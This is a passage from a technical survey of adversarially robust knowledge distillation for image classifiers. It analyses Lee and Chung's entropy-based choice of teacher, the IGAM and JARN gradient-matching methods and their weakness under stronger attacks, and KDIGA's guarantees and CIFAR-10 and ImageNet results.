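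4. The student can raise it only by responding to the noise patches. The response to a noise patch grows in proportion to its own square, so it starts slowly and accelerates until the student has memorised the noise of at least one unlearnable example.
5. An attacker can now take this memorised patch, scale it to fit the perturbation limit and add it to the noise patches of a new example, with the sign that favours the wrong class. The student's response to it outweighs the signal $u$.

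The guarantee for the good teacher holds for only a limited number of training steps, but the bad teacher's student memorises the noise in fewer steps than that.

### How far the assumptions hold

The student cannot respond to $v$ because Lee and Chung fix the relevant weights at zero. Otherwise it could learn $v$ just as it learns $u$, since the two directions play the same role in the model. The theorem thus shows what follows if a student cannot use a feature, but not why a small network would be unable to use one.

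A real student may fail even without this limitation. In another experiment, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and used two of its checkpoints as teachers for new ResNet-18 students. The checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy reduced the student's overfitting, while the final checkpoint increased it. Both teachers had the same architecture as the student, so neither could rely on features that the student was unable to represent. The later one had presumably become confident by memorising images, so a teacher's confidence seems to matter whatever its source. Maroto and colleagues likewise report in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* that students were most robust when the teacher's training had stopped early, both with RSLAD and with their own method, AKD.

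The model also restricts training attacks to the signal patch, where they can only weaken the signal. The test attack in step 5 alters the noise patches, which training attacks never change. Lee and Chung argue that a failure in such an idealised setting must come from the teacher's supervision. But the restriction also makes failure easier to prove, because a student that relied on memorised noise would have a higher training loss if training attacks could alter the noise patches too. Real adversarial training allows changes to every pixel, and the theorem does not establish that memorised noise would be as harmful there.

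The proof also assumes sizes far from those used in practice. It requires the dimension $d$ to be at least on the order of the square of the number of training examples, and the number of unlearnable examples to be at most on the order of $\log d$. For 50,000 examples, that means a dimension in the billions and roughly twenty unlearnable examples. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, and more than 5,000 of the images are unlearnable for a ResNet-18.

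Experiments outside these conditions also agree with the theorem. In a simulation with 200 examples and $d = 100$, the bad teacher's student reached 100% robust training accuracy, but its robust test accuracy fell sharply as the share of unlearnable examples grew. The good teacher's student stayed robust. On CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, the Gowal teacher's student became less robust, while the robustness of the Chen teacher's student hardly changed.

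### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If confident labels on unlearnable images do the damage, a good teacher should have high entropy on them. Lee and Chung turn this into a rule for choosing a teacher before any distillation:

1. Train one network with the student's architecture by PGD adversarial training and keep it at its peak robust accuracy.
2. Attack it on the training images and collect those it misclassifies. They stand in for the unlearnable set, which would otherwise take 60 networks to find.
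3. Run each candidate teacher on these attacked images and average its entropy.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

The candidates must already be more robust than the student could become without a teacher. Lee and Chung applied this filter to all their teachers. The rule would fail without it, because a network that always gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy. The procedure takes one adversarial training run plus one pass over the selected images for each candidate, and it needs only the teachers' output probabilities.

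Across 19 public CIFAR-10 networks, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict it. Lee and Chung then compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher was Gowal's WideResNet-70-16, with 66.10% robust accuracy and an entropy of 0.059. The high-entropy teacher was Chen's WideResNet-34-20, with 57.71% robust accuracy and an entropy of 1.882. The table gives the students' robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at the end of training.

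| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07 | 49.62 |
| IAD | 40.49 | 48.66 |
| RSLAD | 38.40 | 49.86 |
| AdaAD | 40.51 | 52.08 |
| IGDM | 43.91 | 52.73 |
| Average | 40.68 | 50.59 |

Changing the teacher made a difference of 8 to 12 points, while changing the method made a difference of at most 5.5. The two teachers also differ in size and training, so this comparison alone cannot show that entropy was the cause. The correlation across 19 networks is better evidence for the effect of entropy.

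Robust overfitting explains only about half of the gap. Under 20-step PGD, the students ended with average accuracies of 42.46% and 54.97%, down 7.23 and 0.53 points from their peaks, which puts the peaks at about 49.7% and 55.5%. Keeping each student's best checkpoint, as Zi and colleagues did, would reduce the difference from more than twelve points to about six, so a poor teacher would still hurt the student, but much less.

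### How far the two explanations agree

Both of Lee and Chung's papers trace the failure to confident soft labels that allow robust overfitting, and the SAAD paper already ends by suggesting unlearnable images as the underlying cause. The SAAD paper rejects capacity as the main explanation and the later paper brings it back, but they can both be right, because the evidence against a capacity gap is about the size of the teacher and the later paper is about what the student can learn. The Rebuffi network is consistent with both papers, since it is very large yet remains uncertain on the images that a ResNet-18 cannot learn (with an average entropy of 1.58), and its students are robust.

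The explanations differ on which images make the student less robust. With the Bartoldson teacher, about 80% of the training images are non-transferable, but only about 10% are unlearnable for a ResNet-18. Most non-transferable images can therefore be learned, under attack, by at least some ResNet-18 networks. If the theorem applies here, a confident teacher does little harm on those images, and SAAD reduces the weight of many images unnecessarily.

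Neither paper reports how much the two sets overlap. A direct test would flatten a confident teacher's soft labels on the unlearnable images only. If the student then became as robust as one taught by the Chen network, the unlearnable images would be enough to explain the failure. The test would not explain why some highly robust networks are so confident on these images when others of the same size are not, which Lee and Chung also leave open.

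## Matching input gradients across tasks: the method of Chan et al.

All the methods above copy class probabilities, so the teacher and the student must sort images into the same classes. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong (2019) reuse a robust teacher for a different task. Their method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), trains the student on clean images so that its input gradients resemble the teacher's. In one experiment, the teacher had learned robustness only on handwritten digits, yet the student classified CIFAR-10 images with 43.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, 2.4 points below adversarial training.

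### Why robust networks have gradients that look like the image

When displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's shows recognisable parts of the object. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its decisions on many noisy copies of an image, also produces similarly meaningful gradients.

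Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the resemblance with a linear classifier. It has two classes and picks one by the sign of the score $\langle x, z\rangle$, where $z$ holds its weights. The gradient of the score is $z$, and the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|}$$

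For a two-pixel image $x = (3, 4)$, a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) has its decision boundary at a distance of 5 from the image. With weights (4, −2), the classifier chooses the same class, but the distance is only about 0.9. For a given image, the distance is greatest when the gradient points in the same direction as the image.

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, whereas a deep network has a different one at each image. For networks with the common ReLU activation, Etmann and colleagues split each logit into a part that depends on the gradient and a part that comes from the network's bias values. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the chosen class over its closest rival. Then

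$$m(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x m\rangle + b(x), \qquad \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m\|} \;\le\; \frac{|\langle x, \nabla_x m\rangle|}{\|\nabla_x m\|} + \frac{|b(x)|}{\|\nabla_x m\|}$$

The left side of the inequality estimates the distance to the boundary, assuming the network stays linear that far. The first term on the right is the alignment between image and gradient. A robust network therefore needs high alignment or a large bias term, but high alignment does not guarantee robustness. For example, if the gradient has length 1, the inner product is 10 and the bias part is −9.9, then the upper bound is 19.9 although the image lies only 0.1 from the boundary. In experiments by Etmann and colleagues, median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet but levelled off on MNIST.

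This explanation concerns Euclidean distance, while Chan and colleagues test attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Under that limit, the distance to the linear classifier's decision boundary is $|\langle x, z\rangle| / \|z\|_1$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The best $z$ for a single image puts all its weight on the largest pixel value and looks nothing like the image, so the linear case supports IGAM only loosely. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) still described the mechanism behind these gradients as unclear.

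### How IGAM trains the student

IGAM first adapts the teacher to the new task. Chan and colleagues take an adversarially trained network, replace its last layer with one that has an output for each new class, and train only that layer on clean, labelled images for five to ten passes through the data. They freeze all the other weights to preserve the robust features. The student then trains as follows:

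1. Take a batch of clean, labelled images and compute the cross-entropy of each network, $L_T$ for the teacher and $L_S$ for the student.
2. Backpropagate both losses to the pixels to obtain the input gradients $\nabla_x L_T$ and $\nabla_x L_S$.
3. Feed the gradients to a discriminator $D$, a small convolutional network that estimates the probability that a gradient came from the teacher.
4. Update the student's weights to reduce the total loss below.
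5. After every five or ten student updates, update the discriminator to increase $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$, which makes it better at telling the two kinds of gradient apart.

$$L_S + \lambda_{\mathrm{adv}} L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}\,\|\nabla_x L_S - \nabla_x L_T\|_2^2$$

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(\nabla_x L_T)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(\nabla_x L_S)\big)\big]$$

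The idea of training the student against a discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The student lowers $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ by producing gradients that the discriminator classifies as the teacher's. The squared difference compares the student's and teacher's gradients for the same image, pixel by pixel. Chan and colleagues chose the weights separately for each pair of tasks, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{adv}}$ between 0.1 and 5 and $\lambda_{\mathrm{diff}}$ between 10 and 200.

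IGAM needs no adversarial examples once the teacher is robust, but it needs labels throughout. It uses them to train the teacher's new layer, to compute the losses it differentiates to get both gradients, and to train the student to classify.

### Double backpropagation and the cost of training

IGAM needs double backpropagation because the student's loss contains input gradients. Suppose a network has one pixel $x$, one weight $w$ and the loss $(wx)^2/2$, so its input gradient is $w^2x$. If the teacher's gradient is $t$, the squared difference is $(w^2x - t)^2$, and its derivative with respect to the weight is $4wx(w^2x - t)$. In a deep network, software records the first backward pass, which computes the input gradient, and then runs a second backward pass through that record.

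According to *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019), Drucker and Le Cun proposed double backpropagation in 1991 to improve accuracy on clean images by penalising large input gradients. Storing the gradient computation so that it can be differentiated again takes memory. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) extended IGAM, and its method needed about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with about 7 for adversarial training with the same batch size.

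IGAM still runs faster than adversarial training, because its number of backward passes does not grow with the number of attack steps. Chan and colleagues report 347 seconds per epoch, including a share of the time for fine-tuning the teacher, and 815 seconds for adversarial training with a seven-step attack. The 347 seconds exclude the teacher's adversarial training. Chan and colleagues downloaded robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 teachers but trained their own on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels, twice as many images as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels in each. Someone who needs a single CIFAR-10 classifier would therefore save no time by first training such a teacher.

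### Fitting images to the teacher's input size

The student and the teacher may take images of different sizes. Chan and colleagues convert each image with an affine function, which multiplies the pixel values by a fixed matrix and can add a constant:

$$x' = Ax + b, \qquad \nabla_x L_T = A^{\top}\,\nabla_{x'} L_T$$

The second equation uses the chain rule to compute the teacher's gradient with respect to the original pixels, so both gradients have the same size. This works for resizing, cropping and padding.

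The MNIST teacher takes 28×28 greyscale images, while CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 and in colour. Chan and colleagues therefore average the three colour channels and crop two pixels from each edge. The teacher's gradient is then zero along the border, which would let the discriminator easily distinguish it from the student's, so they crop both gradients before comparing them. Averaging the channels also makes the teacher's gradient identical across all three channels at each pixel, so it carries no information about colour.

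The Tiny-ImageNet teacher takes larger images than those in CIFAR-10, so Chan and colleagues tried four ways of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images: resizing by interpolation, padding with the image in the centre, padding with the image at a random position, and a small filter that they trained along with the teacher's last layer.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The students are WideResNet-32-10 networks, and the perturbation limit is 8/255. "Fine-tuned" means a robust network with a new last layer and no student.

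| Task | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary training | 95.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 87.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | fine-tuned MNIST network | 33.4 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | IGAM, MNIST teacher | 93.6 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | fine-tuned Tiny-ImageNet network | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet teacher, resizing | 88.7 | 45.1 |
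| CIFAR-100 | ordinary training | 78.7 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | adversarial training | 60.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network | 49.3 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | IGAM, MNIST teacher | 73.16 | 17.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | IGAM, CIFAR-10 teacher | 62.39 | 21.74 |

On both datasets, the best IGAM student came within two points of an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack and was slightly more accurate on clean images. It also outperformed the corresponding fine-tuned network by a wide margin. Chan and colleagues suggest that frozen features limit what a fine-tuned network can learn about the new task, while the student can adjust all its weights.

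Chan et al. also trained Tiny-ImageNet students with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 teachers. These students beat the ordinary and fine-tuned networks under a five-step attack, and resizing and cropping worked about equally well. Five steps is a weak test, however, and Sarkar and colleagues list 10.12% accuracy for IGAM on this dataset under a 20-step attack.

Chan and colleagues say they show robustness transferring between architectures "for the first time", but Goldblum and colleagues had done this earlier in 2019, when they used ARD to distill a WideResNet into a MobileNetV2. IGAM was new in transferring robustness across both architectures and tasks without attacking the student during training.

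In Chan and colleagues' ablation, the discriminator contributed more to robustness than the squared difference. With the CIFAR-10 teacher on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 3.9% with the squared difference alone, 16.0% with the discriminator alone and 21.7% with both. Raising the discriminator's weight from 0 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 62.4%. Sarkar and colleagues found the opposite order on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 59.59% with their full method, 54.83% without the discriminator and 41.43% without the squared difference. However, they gave the squared difference twice the weight used in Chan and colleagues' ablation, and their teacher was trained on the same task as the student. The two ablations therefore don't show which term matters more in general.

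### What an MNIST teacher could pass on

The fine-tuned MNIST network calls IGAM's explanation into question. It differs from the teacher only in that its last layer was trained for 100 passes instead of 10, on top of the same frozen features. On CIFAR-10 it classified 33.4% of clean images correctly and 0.12% of attacked ones. A teacher like this has almost no robustness on CIFAR-10, yet its student classified 43.5% of attacked images correctly.

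Chan and colleagues correctly point out that a robust network need not be accurate, since it may keep giving the same wrong answer however an attacker alters the image. But this does not show that the MNIST teacher was robust, because the attack changed more than 99% of the fine-tuned network's correct decisions.

The student's gradients do not look much like the teacher's either. Chan and colleagues describe the fine-tuned MNIST network's gradients as sparse and note that the student's show more of the object than they would expect from such a teacher. The student's apparent robustness may therefore come from constraining its gradients at all, not from anything specific to a robust teacher.

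Chan and colleagues do not report a run with a non-robust teacher, which would test whether the teacher's robustness matters. They could have trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way, fine-tuned its last layer and used it in the same procedure. A student with about 43% robust accuracy would have shown that the teacher's robustness was irrelevant. Sarkar and colleagues did compare teachers. Their CIFAR-10 student reached 59.59% with a teacher adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, but 46.60% with one adversarially trained on Tiny-ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The choice of teacher clearly matters in their method, but both teachers were adversarially trained, so the comparison does not test a non-robust one.

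Another useful control would penalise the size of the student's gradient and ignore the teacher. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that this penalty alone can achieve more than 90% of the best robustness on ImageNet, using 63% of the computation and no attacks during training. The penalty works well only if the network's activation functions are smooth. In the earlier paper on Jacobian regularisation, Chan and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on CIFAR-10, and the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%. Its clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above that of an ordinary network, so the penalty may have been too weak.

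The direction of the gradient can also help without a robust teacher. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images to align the gradient of each class's logit with a chosen direction. They measured alignment by angle, so the gradient's size did not matter. In their crudest version, the chosen direction led from the current image to one arbitrary training image of the class. Their best version took its directions from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

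| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 |
| Directions towards one image per class | 79.46 | 13.50 |
| Directions from a diffusion model | 78.56 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial | 82.49 | 37.59 |

Even the crude directions produced some robustness that survived AutoAttack. Ganz and colleagues note that neither IGAM nor KDIGA, the gradient-matching method of Shao and colleagues, can show whether image-like gradients cause robustness, because both use an adversarially trained teacher. Their own results suggest that image-like gradients from almost any source could produce part of IGAM's gain. The teacher may also contribute, since these results still fall short of adversarial training.

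### More attack steps and the JARN re-test

The 43.5% figure depends on the attack having finished its work after 20 steps. Chan and colleagues report accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several numbers of steps:

| Network | FGSM | 5 steps | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.2 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.4 | 45.3 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, resizing | 54.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
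| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, centred padding | 51.6 | 52.2 | 46.6 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 42.5 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, random padding | 35.8 | 43.9 | 40.1 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 37.6 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, learned filter | 65.0 | 58.8 | 44.5 | 32.4 | 22.4 | 18.7 |
| IGAM, MNIST teacher | 67.8 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | – | – |

The students with resizing and centred padding lose little accuracy after 20 steps, much like the adversarially trained network. The accuracy of the student with the learned filter falls from 32.4% to 18.7% and is still falling at the end. With random padding, the single-step attack does more damage than PGD with 100 steps, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

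The MNIST-taught student resembles the one with the learned filter. Its accuracy is high on clean images and under the weakest attacks, then drops by more than 13 points between 10 and 20 steps. The learned-filter student lost about 12 points over the same interval and almost 14 more by step 100. Chan and colleagues stopped at 20 steps for the MNIST-taught student, so IGAM's most surprising result is also its least well tested.

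Its clean accuracy of 93.6% is another reason for doubt. Croce and Hein tested several CIFAR-10 networks with more than 92% clean accuracy, and none exceeded 29.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, although the original papers had reported up to 66.9%.

One of those networks came from JARN (Jacobian adversarially regularised networks), the method from Chan and colleagues' earlier paper. JARN also uses a discriminator but has no teacher. A small extra layer adjusts the range of the classifier's input gradient, and the classifier learns to make the result indistinguishable from a real training image. The classifier also trains on images with random noise, which accounts for part of its robustness. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 7.48% with noise alone and 15.5% with JARN.

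AutoAttack reduced JARN's robust accuracy to 0.26%. PGD with an adaptive step size and the ordinary cross-entropy loss alone reduced it to 2.06%, so most of the reported robustness was due to an attack that ran too briefly or took poorly chosen steps. JARN's accuracy had already been falling quickly with more attack steps, from 50.0% after 5 to 27.6% after 10 and 15.5% after 20.

Chan and colleagues checked JARN for gradient masking by attacking it with adversarial examples made on another network. These were less effective than direct attacks, which they took as evidence against masking. But this comparison cannot show that a longer direct attack would succeed on almost every input. Chan and colleagues also combined JARN with single-step adversarial training and reported 46.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Sarkar and colleagues list the AutoAttack figure under the combined version's name,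 but it does not apply to that version.

There seems to be no published AutoAttack result for IGAM. Sarkar and colleagues mark it as not available, and Awais, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *MixACM*, repeat the 43.0% under 100-step PGD but leave the AutoAttack entry blank. Sarkar and colleagues report 54.71% under AutoAttack for their extension of IGAM, which uses a CIFAR-10 teacher and adds a second training phase that pushes the student's gradient to concentrate on the pixels that matter most to the teacher. Gradient matching can therefore produce robustness to AutoAttack when the teacher and student share a task, but this result does not show that the MNIST-taught student is robust to it.

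### What the theorem proves

Chan and colleagues prove that $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ reaches its global minimum when the student's input gradients equal the teacher's. The proof first assumes the best possible discriminator. Let $P_T$ and $P_S$ be the distributions of the two networks' gradients over all images. The loss then becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P_T\,\|\,P_S) - \log 4$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero only if the distributions agree. Equal gradients make it zero.

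However, other students can reach the same minimum. The discriminator receives gradients without the images they belong to, so a student could produce the teacher's gradient for a ship when shown a cat, and vice versa, without changing the distribution. The squared-difference term rules this out, but the theorem does not cover that term. The theorem also does not prove that training with a real discriminator gets close to the minimum.

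Chan and colleagues use the inequality of Etmann and colleagues to connect equal gradients to robustness. They argue that a student with the teacher's gradients inherits the teacher's alignment, and with it a high upper bound on robustness. However, a high upper bound does not guarantee that the student is robust.

The method matches gradients of the loss, which also depend on each network's confidence. With two classes, the length of this gradient is $(1 - p_y)\,\|\nabla_x m\|$, where $m$ is the correct class's lead in logits. Suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, the student gives it 0.99, and their input gradients are equal. The student's lead must then change forty times as fast as the teacher's when the pixels change. Its lead is only about eleven times as large as the teacher's, so its estimated distance to the decision boundary is about 28% of the teacher's.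 This matters most when the teacher does badly on the new task, since its confidence will often differ from an accurate student's.

Finally, matching gradients on clean images constrains the student's slope there and nothing beyond. In the one-dimensional example used above for soft labels, the training inputs were the whole numbers. A student that computes

$$f_S(x) = f_T(x) + c\,\sin^2(k\pi x)$$

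for a whole number $k$ has both the teacher's output and the teacher's slope at every training input. At a distance of $1/(2k)$ from each of them, its output differs from the teacher's by $c$. Since $k$ can be as large as one likes, this point can lie within any perturbation limit.

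## Matching input gradients within one task: KDIGA and IGDM

When the teacher and the student solve the same task, the student can match both the teacher's soft labels and its input gradients, and the gradients come from a network that is good at that task. KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment) computes both networks' input gradients on clean images and penalises the distance between the two gradients. IGDM (the indirect gradient distillation module) is added to adversarial distillation and estimates the gradients from changes in the networks' outputs.

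### KDIGA's loss and cost

Shao and colleagues add one term to the usual distillation loss:

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(p_S(x), y\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{t}(x)\,\|\,p_S^{t}(x)\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{IGA}}\,\|\nabla_x L_S - \nabla_x L_T\|_2$$

Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and the teacher's cross-entropy on the correct label. Each training step runs both networks on clean images, backpropagates both losses to the pixels and updates the student by double backpropagation. KDIGA uses no discriminator and does not require fine-tuning the teacher. It needs labels even if $\lambda_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is zero, because both gradients depend on them.

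Shao and colleagues say KDIGA takes less computation than ARD but report no training times. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* counts five passes through the network for a training step with a gradient penalty and 22 for one with a ten-step attack. But KDIGA also needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher, while ARD needs only a forward pass. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, the teacher's passes account for most of the computation, so KDIGA may not save any.

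### What the robustness guarantee assumes

Shao and colleagues prove that a KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher under two assumptions. The student must be perfect, meaning that its loss is zero at every data point. Both networks must also be locally linear, so that every logit changes in a straight line as the pixels change within the attacker's reach. With $f$ for the logits and $J$ for their derivatives with respect to the pixels, the argument is

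$$f_S(x+\delta) = f_S(x) + J_S\,\delta = f_T(x) + J_T\,\delta = f_T(x+\delta)$$

The student then gives the same answer as the teacher at every point an attacker can reach.

No real student is perfect in this sense. The cross-entropy is zero only if the student gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax with finite logits never does. For the KL term to be zero too, the teacher would have to do the same, and its soft labels would then be identical to the correct labels. Zero loss would also invalidate the proof, because at a probability of exactly 1 the input gradient of the cross-entropy is zero whatever the slopes of the logits. The student's and teacher's gradients would then be equal even if the slopes of their logits differed. The proof excludes a probability of exactly 1, although its assumption of zero loss requires it.

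Dropping the cross-entropy term removes the contradiction but leaves another gap in the argument. KDIGA matches only the gradient of the loss, while the proof requires the gradients of all the logits to match. Suppose both networks give three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first class is correct. The teacher's logits do not depend on a certain pixel, but the student's second logit rises by 50 per unit of that pixel and its third falls by 50. In the gradient of the student's loss, these slopes contribute 0.2 × 50 and −0.2 × 50, which cancel. Both networks therefore have a loss gradient of zero for that pixel, even though their logit gradients differ.

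The two networks agree in their outputs and gradients, and both are linear. Yet raising the pixel by 0.03, which is less than 8/255, raises the student's second logit by 1.5. That logit trailed the first by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, so the student now chooses the wrong class, but the teacher does not. Matching a separate gradient for every class would remove this mismatch. Ganz and colleagues use a loss with one such term per class, but it needs many more backward passes.

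Local linearity is also doubtful for a student that trains only on clean images. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, but each piece may be much smaller than the region an attacker can reach. Lee and colleagues measured how well a linear approximation predicts the outputs on CIFAR-100 under random noise of up to 8/255. In three adversarially trained teachers, the error was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the size of the output. In a ResNet-18, the error stayed small during adversarial training and ARD but kept growing during ordinary training. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes how defences that shrink gradients only at the training points leave sharp curvature nearby.

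### A bound without these assumptions

Shao and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any student and teacher:

$$\big|L_S(x+\delta) - L_T(x+\delta)\big| \le \gamma_S + \gamma_T + L_S(x) + L_T(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_S - \nabla_x L_T\|$$

The term $\gamma$ measures how far the loss departs from linearity, as the largest error, within the perturbation limit, of predicting the loss from its value and gradient at the clean image. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) introduced this measure and trains networks to keep it small. With two attack steps per update, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached 44.50% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0% and a jagged loss surface. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a relative version of this error to measure gradient masking.

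The bound is too loose to guarantee that the KDIGA student is robust. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation limit of 8/255, the student's $\gamma$ averaged 4.9. A loss that high means a probability below 1% for the correct class, and the loss must be below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to guarantee a correct decision. KDIGA also penalises the Euclidean distance between the gradients, but for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, the bound needs the sum of their absolute differences. For a CIFAR-10 image, that sum can be up to 55 times the Euclidean distance.

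### KDIGA on CIFAR-10

Shao and colleagues used the same TRADES WideResNet teacher and MobileNetV2 student as in their plain-distillation experiment, and combined KDIGA with ARD in two ways. KDIGA-ARD-C adds gradient matching on clean images and leaves the rest of ARD unchanged. KDIGA-ARD-A matches both outputs and gradients on attacked images. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under 20-step PGD.

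| Student's training | Clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | $\gamma_S$ at 8/255 | Gradient distance to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 91.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 21.69 | 4.10 |
| Plain distillation | 92.56 | 12.55 | 5.97 | 10.29 | 1.96 |
| KDIGA | 93.03 | 30.16 | 17.81 | 4.91 | 0.59 |
| ARD | 91.65 | 49.49 | 20.73 | 3.03 | 0.57 |
| KDIGA-ARD-C | 92.22 | 53.46 | 25.85 | 2.42 | 0.34 |
| KDIGA-ARD-A | 90.67 | 52.58 | 27.50 | 2.44 | 0.38 |

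KDIGA's robust accuracy at 8/255 was three times that of plain distillation, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. Shao and colleagues call its robustness comparable to ARD's, which is fair at 8/255 but not at 4/255, where ARD led by 19 points. The KDIGA and ARD students' input gradients were about equally close to the teacher's, even though ARD does not train the student to match them. The ARD student was closer to linear, which may explain its lead.

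The baselines are weak because training gave the correct labels half the weight in every distilled student's loss. The same weighting had already removed most of the robustness in clean-image distillation. Without the label term, Goldblum and colleagues' comparable students reached 21.69% with plain distillation, more than KDIGA, and 50.42% with ARD, far above the best combination in the table. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that ARD is more robust without the label term, but they kept the term to preserve clean accuracy.

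These results show that gradient matching can undo part of the damage that the correct labels do. Shao and colleagues report no KDIGA run without the label term, so their results don't show how much gradient matching adds to soft labels alone. They also report no AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-10.

### KDIGA on ImageNet and with ordinary teachers

On ImageNet, Shao and colleagues tested transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. They attacked 1,000 test images with 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. "Robust" in the table means adversarially trained at 4/255.

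| Network | Teacher | Clean (%) | PGD at 0.003 (%) | AutoAttack at 0.003 (%) | AutoAttack at 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | none | 63.1 | 59.4 | 42.5 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 68.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | robust ResNet-50 | 54.2 | 37.5 | 31.9 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary ViT-S/16 | 60.0 | 32.7 | 25.0 | 0.7 |
| ViT-S/16 | none | 77.6 | 24.6 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-S/16, already trained | robust ResNet-50 | 77.7 | 50.4 | 32.6 | 1.1 |

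With the robust ResNet-50 as teacher, KDIGA raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD at 0.003 from 1.5% with plain distillation to 37.5%. Most of this gain remained under AutoAttack, so gradient masking cannot explain it. Larger students did better, up to 44.7% for a ResNet-101. The vision transformer, which was already trained when distillation began, gained robustness without losing clean accuracy.

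These gains hold only for very small perturbations. The limits of 0.003 and 0.01 are about 0.77/255 and 2.6/255, both below the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. At 0.01, AutoAttack reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to 3.9%, while its teacher kept 30.0%. Shao and colleagues could not compare the two methods on ImageNet because ARD did not converge in their setting.

The ordinarily trained ViT teacher provides a test that IGAM lacked. Under AutoAttack at 0.003, this teacher had 6.0% robust accuracy, but its ResNet-18 student reached 25.0%, more than three quarters of the robust accuracy of the robust teacher's student. Shao and colleagues present this as evidence that a student can surpass its teacher. The student cannot have inherited robustness that its teacher lacked, so the gradient term must help in some other way.

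This may be because a confident teacher's input gradient is close to zero, so matching it pushes the student's gradient towards zero too, much as a penalty on gradient size would. The robust teacher still helps, and its relative advantage grows with the limit. At a limit of 0.01, its student was five times as accurate.

### How IGDM estimates gradients from outputs

Lee and colleagues avoid computing input gradients in the loss. If a network is nearly linear around $x$, its outputs on either side of $x$ are

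$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta, \qquad f(x-\delta) \approx f(x) - J\delta$$

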